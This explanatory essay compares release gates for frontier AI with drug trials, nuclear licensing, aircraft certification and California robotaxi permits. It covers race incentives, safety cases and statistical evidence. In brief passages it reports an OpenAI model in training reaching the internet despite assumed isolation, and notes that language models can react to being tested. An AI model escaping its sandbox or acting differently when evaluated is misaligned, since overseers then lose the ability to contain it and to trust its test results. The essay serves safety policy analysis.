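A developer that holds a model back alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. Suppose two developers each have a model that needs another month of tests. A developer that waits loses 5. If only one of them waits, it also loses customers worth 20 to the other. Launching without the tests causes an expected harm of 80, a tenth of which falls on the developer that launches. The table gives the first developer's result.

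| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | −5 | −25 |
| Developer launches | +12 | −8 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer is 17 better off launching than waiting. The rival faces the same choice, so both launch and each ends up with −8, although each would have had −5 if both had waited. The public bears another 144 of harm. Better judgement at either company's gate wouldn't solve this problem, because both have judged their own interests correctly.

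Competition can also distort judgement. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* in 2024 that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning" about cutting tests short to keep up. OpenAI and Anthropic have cited rivals when loosening their policies.

The usual proposal is a shared gate that every developer must pass. In the example, a penalty above 17 for launching early would make waiting the better choice for both developers. If inspectors caught only half of the early launches, the penalty would have to exceed 34. A shared gate therefore needs people who can detect violations and people who can punish them.

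OpenAI called for international standards in September, partly to solve such collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Under their proposal, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a set level. At the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The limits could rise as safety methods improved.

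Altman and Brockman argue that common standards would let developers keep improving their models without putting careful developers at a disadvantage. They cite OpenAI's pause, which the company had to decide on without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. But they leave open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. Without enforcement, each developer still gains 17 by launching. A few hours earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published proposals for legislation on the pace of AI development, and a law could supply the missing penalty.

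The levels are also hard to measure. OpenAI wants to base them mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model considerably more dangerous without crossing the level. OpenAI has published its own models' figures to help create a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

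A shared gate may also leave out the developers who most need one. Those who sign up will fear losing ground to those who don't, particularly competitors abroad. An agreement among competitors to hold back products can also look like a cartel, and large companies could set requirements that only they can afford to meet. A government that set the standard itself would avoid some of these problems, but it would need enough expertise to judge the developers' evidence. No government has nearly as much experience with AI as the FAA had with aircraft.

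Developers sometimes wait even without a shared gate. Anthropic delayed the first phase of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. A delay of weeks may do little harm to a leading company. Waiting is harder when a model fails its gate, has no obvious fix and would earn billions, while a rival is about to release a similar one.

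## How medicine, nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars use gates

A drug company can't skip its last trial to beat a rival to market, because it can't sell the drug until a regulator approves it. Nuclear plants, airliners and robotaxis also need permission from someone outside the company.

### Drugs

Companies test a new drug on people in three phases. In Phase I they usually give it to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find out which doses are tolerable. In Phase II they test it in up to several hundred patients to get a first idea of whether it works. In Phase III they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Before the first trial, the company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results, and the agency has 30 days to block the trial. The company then mostly decides for itself whether to go on to the next phase, though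 the FDA can halt a trial at any time. After the trials, the FDA decides whether the company may sell the drug.

Most drugs fail at some step. *New Clinical Development Success Rates 2011-2020 Report*, by the American biotechnology trade association BIO and two partners, gives the share that pass each one. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* has figures for a slightly later decade.

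| Step | Share that passed, 2011–2020 | Share that passed, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52% | 47% |
| Phase II | 29% | 28% |
| Phase III | 58% | 55% |
| Regulator's review | 91% | 92% |
| All four | 8% | 6.7% |

Phase II could be a fairly good gate even though 42% of the drugs that pass it go on to fail Phase III. Suppose 200 of 1,000 drugs entering Phase II work, and Phase II passes 90% of those and 14% of the useless ones. Then 180 working drugs and 112 useless ones reach Phase III. Useless drugs make up 38% of that group, although Phase II stopped six in seven of them. If Phase III passes 90% of the working drugs and 2.5% of the useless ones, 56% pass, close to the real 58%, and fewer than 2% of the drugs that pass are useless.

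A high failure rate at a late gate therefore means the early gates can't replace it. Without Phase III, more than a third of the drugs on sale in this example would have no effect. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) calls Phase III failures the most expensive kind, so companies would like to catch bad drugs sooner. But a stricter Phase II would also reject more good ones.

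Companies see their Phase III results before they apply for approval and seldom apply with bad ones, so the FDA's 91% approval rate doesn't mean that its review is lenient. That rate includes drugs that the FDA first refused with a complete response letter. Companies also drop drugs that they don't expect to sell, so the rates for the earlier phases reflect commercial decisions as well as safety ones.

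Some harms still get through all four steps. The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and more than 20 million Americans took it. In 2004 a longer trial found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes after 18 months of use, and Merck withdrew it within days. The FDA researcher David Graham and colleagues estimated that by then the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Heart attacks are common without the drug, so the early trials were unlikely to detect the increase.

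### Nuclear plants

A nuclear regulator makes much of its decision before the plant exists. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the design and the site, and may then issue a combined licence to build and run the plant. The licence lists inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass before anyone loads fuel. Vogtle 3, a reactor in Georgia, got its licence in 2012 and had to complete nearly 400 of these checks. The NRC allowed fuel loading in August 2022. The reactor started up in March 2023, reached full power in May and entered commercial service in July.

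Operators raise the power of a new reactor in steps, for example to 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100%. They stop at each level to compare temperatures, pressures and neutron counts with predictions. Engineers call a stop a hold point if work may not continue until a named person or authority agrees. In Britain, the nuclear regulator can choose stages that the operator may not begin without its consent.

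Low power limits the harm an accident can do. A large reactor produces about 3,400 megawatts of heat at full power. Just after it shuts down, the fuel still gives off over 200 megawatts, which pumps have to carry away. If the reactor has run only at 5% power, the leftover heat is at most about 11 megawatts, so staff have much longer to act if a pump fails.

In September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was running at 9% power when a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply. After about 20 minutes they noticed the open valve and closed off the leak, and the fuel was not damaged. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, urged the company to warn its other customers, but it didn't.

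Eighteen months later, the equivalent valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a Babcock & Wilcox reactor that had been in commercial service for three months and was running at 97% power. The operators made the same mistake, the valve stayed open for over two hours, and about half the core melted. The fault had done little harm when it first appeared at low power, but nobody had told the people running Three Mile Island about it. American utilities responded by founding an institute that inspects their plants and passes on reports of such events.

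The NRC's target for core damage is less than one accident in 10,000 years of reactor operation. Five large power reactors have had severe meltdowns in about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, three of them in the Fukushima disaster. That record is worse than the target, though it consists mostly of older designs. Operators can stop a chain reaction in seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat. At Fukushima, the running reactors had shut down correctly before the tsunami cut the power to their cooling systems.

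### Aircraft

At the start of certification, an aircraft manufacturer and its regulator agree which rules the design must meet and how the manufacturer will show that it does. The evidence consists of engineering analysis, ground tests and flight tests. The manufacturer's pilots fly first, within a narrow range of speeds and altitudes that they gradually widen, and the regulator's pilots join later. If a test fails, the manufacturer changes the design and repeats the work that the change affects. When the regulator is satisfied, it issues a type certificate for the design, and only then can airlines carry passengers in the aircraft.

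The regulator keeps monitoring the design for as long as anyone flies it. Airlines and manufacturers must report faults, and the regulator can order them to inspect, repair or ground the aircraft.

During certification of the 787, Boeing estimated that one of its new lithium batteries would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, when the fleet had flown about 52,000 hours, two batteries failed within nine days. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more failures in that many hours would have been about one in 74,000. Only 50 of the aircraft were in service when the FAA grounded them on the day of the second failure. The FAA responded far more slowly to the 737 MAX crashes.

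Boeing didn't know exactly why the batteries had failed. It redesigned them and enclosed each one in a steel box with a vent to the outside, so that a fire could do little damage. The 787 returned to service in the spring. The following January, a cell failed in a parked 787 in Tokyo, and the box contained the damage. Containing a fault can be a sound repair when nobody can find the cause, provided the engineers test the container.

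Aviation regulators have also used numerical criteria to relax a limit gradually. They long required twin-engined airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, in case an engine failed. In 1985 the FAA began to allow 120 minutes if the type of engine shut down in flight no more than about 0.05 times per 1,000 hours. In 1988 it allowed 180 minutes, but lowered the shutdown limit to 0.02 and normally required an airline to have a year's experience at 120 minutes first.

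The stricter limit more than made up for the longer distance. On a ten-hour flight with the earlier limits, the chance that an engine fails is 20 engine-hours × 0.00005, or one in 1,000. The chance that the other engine fails during the two hours to an airport is one in 10,000, so both fail on about one flight in 10 million. With the later limits, the same calculation gives one flight in 42 million, even though the aircraft may be three hours from an airport. These figures assume that the failures are unrelated. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines could cause both to fail, so the rules restrict having one person do the same job on both during one maintenance visit.

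The airline industry's trade association counted seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024. Few people would have predicted this record from the flight tests alone, and much of it comes from decades of reporting faults and fixing them.

### Cruise

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the current stages. A company tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to deploy them. It must drive 50,000 miles in each testing phase and prepare a safety case covering the vehicles' hardware, software and operations.

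The mileage requirement is weak evidence by itself. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without an injury rules out only rates above 60 injury crashes per million miles. Human drivers have about 3.8 per million miles in the cities where Waymo operates, according to Waymo, so a car 15 times as dangerous as a human driver could complete the test without an injury. The DMV therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case.

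On 10 August 2023, under earlier rules, the commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023) reports that the DMV cut the number of cars Cruise could run from 300 to 150. This was a reasonable hold because, although it didn't make each car safer, it halved the expected number of accidents while the DMV investigated.

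On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, as a car usually should after a minor crash. It dragged her 20 feet, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information. According to KQED's *California DMV pumps the brakes on Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco*, Cruise had not disclosed the full details of a collision. The DMV left the permit for testing with a safety driver in place, so Cruise went back to the first stage instead of losing all its permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's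 robotaxi business in December 2024.

The DMV suspended Cruise 75 days after the company received its widest permission. The DMV could act quickly once it knew what had happened, but it relied on Cruise for much of that information, as the FAA had relied on Boeing with the 737 MAX.

### Waymo

Waymo expanded more slowly. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and then added San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. In early 2024 the commission suspended Waymo's request to expand, then approved it and also allowed freeway driving. Waymo said it had no immediate plans to use freeways, and it carried its first freeway passengers in November 2025.

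Later that month, the DMV approved an area covering the whole Bay Area and most of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo also had to ask the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. A CPUC (2026) letter addressed the plan the following August, and Waymo expanded its service that month.

Waymo has a very good safety record on city streets. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had about three crashes with serious injuries over that distance, compared with about 58 for human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the insurer-funded research group IIHS, supports Waymo's figures. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, it found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people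 report to the police than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The researchers could not calculate a rate for Cruise or any other company because none of the others had published its driverless mileage.

Waymo's human benchmarks leave out freeways, so this record is weak evidence about freeway driving. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service after cars drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that it returned to freeways in July, after changing the software. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of freeway near Burlingame, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing the traffic.

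Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, but Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that three cars drove into closed lanes three days later. It reports 11 such entries since 1 October. The DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* says the company was still working on a repair when it issued another recall on 19 November.

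A pilot of ordinary trips would probably have missed this fault. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, or about 3 million in six weeks. If one in ten of those trips used a freeway, the 11 entries would amount to one per 27,000 freeway trips, and a pilot of 3,000 freeway trips would have had a 10% chance of including one. Waymo could learn much more by sending cars towards lanes closed in many different ways on a test track.

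The DMV blocked Waymo from freeways after near misses that caused no collisions or injuries, and left its city service alone. One reason for caution is that road workers bear a risk they didn't choose, and another is that thousands of cars with the same software can repeat the same mistake. The block may have been an overreaction if it pushed passengers into more dangerous human-driven cars, but nobody has published a comparison that would establish this for freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it can return.

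An earlier Waymo software update also seems to have failed. Waymo made it in late 2025 because its cars sometimes passed stopped school buses, but The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the recorded violations happened afterward. Federal regulators are investigating whether the update was adequate. Waymo says it has received no citations for passing stopped school buses since March 2026.

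### The regimes compared

| | What each stage exposes | What evidence the gate needs | Who decides | What a failure triggers | Whether the product can be withdrawn | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Tens, then hundreds, then thousands of patients | Trials with outcomes set in advance | The company between phases, the regulator before sale | A new trial, a narrower use or abandonment | Within days, but the harm to patients remains | About 8% of candidates reach the market, and some slow or rare harms get through |
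| Nuclear plants | A fuelled reactor at rising power | Design analysis, inspections and measurements at each power level | The regulator, and the operator within its licence | A hold or shutdown until repair | The reaction stops in seconds, but the fuel still needs cooling | Five severe meltdowns in about 20,000 reactor-years |
| Aircraft | Test crews, then passengers, then longer routes | Analysis, ground and flight tests, then faults in service | The regulator, with many checks by manufacturers' staff | Redesign, ordered repairs or grounding | Within days | Seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024 |
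| Self-driving cars in California | Roads with a safety driver, then without one, then with passengers over wider areas | Test miles and a safety case | Two state agencies | A smaller fleet, banned roads, suspension or recall | Within hours or days | Waymo crashes far less than people on city streets but failed repeatedly at freeway roadworks |
| Frontier AI | A sandbox, then staff, selected customers and the public | Tests of abilities, alignment and safeguards, mostly without a published pass mark | Mostly the developer | Tighter limits, retraining, delay or cancellation | Within minutes if hosted, never if the weights are public | A few years of use, with no agreed way to count accidents |

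### A product that changes after its test

Ten years after a drug is approved, patients still take the same molecule that the trial tested. An airliner also keeps its approved design unless the manufacturer gets approval for a change. But AI developers replace their models within months. OpenAI, for example, went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra in about four months. A Phase III trial commonly takes one to four years, so a trial of that length for an AI model would finish long after customers had moved to another one. A developer can also give a model new tools without changing the model itself.

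Under guidance that the FDA completed in December 2024, the maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a plan for future updates along with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without another application, but any other significant change needs a new review. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for its own gates by listing in advance which updates and tools need only a regression test and which send the model back a stage.

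Medicine also has experience with tests that change people's behaviour. Patients often feel better because they believe they are receiving a treatment, so researchers hide who gets the drug and who gets the placebo. This works because the drug itself, unlike a language model, can't react to being in a trial. A language model's testers have to hide the whole test from it, which is much harder than hiding which treatment a patient gets.

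It is also hard to say what a general-purpose model is for. A drug's approval names a disease, an aircraft's certificate sets limits on weight and speed, and a robotaxi's permit names the roads it may use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety standards start from a product's intended use and foreseeable misuse. It finds that methods for anticipating AI misuse are still immature, because what a model can do depends on its instructions, its tools and the systems around it. Most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their models.

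Medicine has a milder form of this problem because doctors can prescribe a drug for diseases other than the one it was approved for. In AI, the access tiers for Astra partly solve the problem. Approving a model for vetted defenders who repair their own networks is more like approving a drug for one disease than releasing the model for every lawful purpose would be.

### Standards that came from accidents

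The older sectors got many of their rules from disasters. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died from a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress also required companies to prove that drugs worked. Aircraft accidents have led to many rules about particular parts and procedures.

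AI developers can copy the resulting procedures without repeating the accidents. Trial phases, hold points and the duty to report faults don't depend on the chemistry of drugs or the physics of reactors. The numbers are harder to copy, because an engine's shutdown rate comes from millions of hours of similar operation, and AI developers have no comparable data on catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

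A regulator can set a target before there have been enough accidents to estimate the risk. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already faced. That risk was about five in 10,000 a year, so the plant could add at most five in 10 million. A government could set a limit for AI in the same way. Developers couldn't yet show convincingly that they met it, but they would have to explain how large they thought the risk was, and reviewers could compare that estimate with the limit.

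To test security against malicious people, the NRC also has a trained team stage a mock attack on each American nuclear plant every few years while the guards try to stop it. AI developers already hire people to attack their safeguards, but the developers usually choose the attackers, the timing and what to publish. If an outside authority made those choices, developers would have less opportunity to arrange an easy test.

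Strict licensing also causes harm when it delays safer technology. *Our World in Data* estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including the major accidents. A large reactor produces almost 9 terawatt-hours a year. If it would have replaced coal plants with that death rate, each year of delay leads to about 200 deaths. Modern coal plants are cleaner, and poor construction causes many nuclear delays, so regulators aren't responsible for all of those deaths. But a country that licensed every AI model as strictly as a nuclear reactor would probably hold back many useful systems whose worst failure would do far less harm than a meltdown.

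Outside licensing seems most valuable for the few models whose failure could be that serious. Even then, the licensing body needs its own way to find out what happened, since the regulators of Cruise and Boeing both made decisions without important facts.

### What is easier with AI

An AI developer can run a model a thousand times from the same starting condition, then change one sentence of the instructions and compare the results. A drug company can't do this with a patient. AISI made this kind of change when it told Astra that anything not listed was out of scope. The developer can also keep a complete record of what the model did, while accident investigators often have to work from wreckage. It can then replay an old failure to test a new safeguard, as OpenAI did with its long-running model.

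Repeated runs are worth less than their number suggests, however. If two runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, the second adds little. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, r, between runs of one scenario. With m runs of each scenario, n runs in total are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Suppose a developer runs 100 scenarios 100 times each and r is 0.5. The 10,000 runs are worth only about 198 independent ones, and no number of further repeats could raise this above 200. A thousand different scenarios, each run ten times, would be worth about 1,800 for the same number of runs. In a large drug trial, each patient brings a different body and history, so 3,000 patients can be better evidence than 10,000 runs of a few artificial tests.

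Hosted AI models are also easy to withdraw. OpenAI can stop research work in under a minute, and it rolled back the GPT-4o update in about a day. Waymo has a similar advantage because it owns its cars. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, a Waymo car drove onto a flooded road on 20 April 2026, and every affected car had received an interim update by the end of that day.

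Fast rollback makes early stages safer, except where a harm is instant or can't be undone, so developers can learn more from real use than a drug company can. But a fast update may not fix the problem. Waymo's school bus and freeway updates reached the whole fleet, and cars with the new software went on making the same mistakes. Of these products, a robotaxi is the most like an AI agent, because it runs on learned software that its owner updates often and it meets situations nobody planned for. AI developers should therefore expect some of their own quick repairs to fail too, and should keep exposure low until they finish a new test.

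### Whether safety cases transfer

Supporters of safety cases for AI point to their long use in other industries. Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, and other industries followed. Safety cases suit new technology because the regulator doesn't have to know in advance which design rules to impose. The developer argues that its own system is safe, and reviewers look for flaws in the argument. California now requires safety cases for robotaxis, which also depend on machine learning, so the method can be used even when engineers can't fully calculate how a system will behave.

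Feakins and colleagues accept that some uses of frontier AI are safety-critical, but they doubt that the record of safety cases in older industries applies to the AI versions. If AI developers use the name but start arguing for safety only after development, the method's success elsewhere is no reason to trust their safety cases. One published sketch, for example, uses test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but gives no argument for why those results are enough. Another proposal would turn safety cases into fixed standards, which would remove the flexibility that made them attractive.

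Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, but they also worry about "paper safety", where a document only confirms what everyone has already decided.

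On 2 September 2006 a British air force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably touched a hot pipe. The aircraft had a recent safety case, prepared mainly by its manufacturer, BAE Systems. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case was full of errors and that the people who wrote it had missed the danger. They had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for over 30 years. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified when it handed over the work, and the air force's reviewers didn't notice.

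A poor safety case can therefore be worse than none, because it reassures people who would otherwise have checked. But a written safety case can also help when something goes wrong. When an OpenAI model in training reached the internet in September, staff could see from the safety case that the assumption about isolation had failed and the one about monitoring had held, so they knew what to repair. This is only one incident, and the account is OpenAI's own, but the benefit didn't depend on a precise estimate of risk.

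Reviewers can check for the Nimrod's problem by asking what the developer changed because of its safety case. If work on the case led the developer to alter a design, drop a tool or delay a stage, somebody was probably looking for dangers. If it led to no changes over several generations of models, reviewers should suspect that the developer wrote the case after making up its mind.
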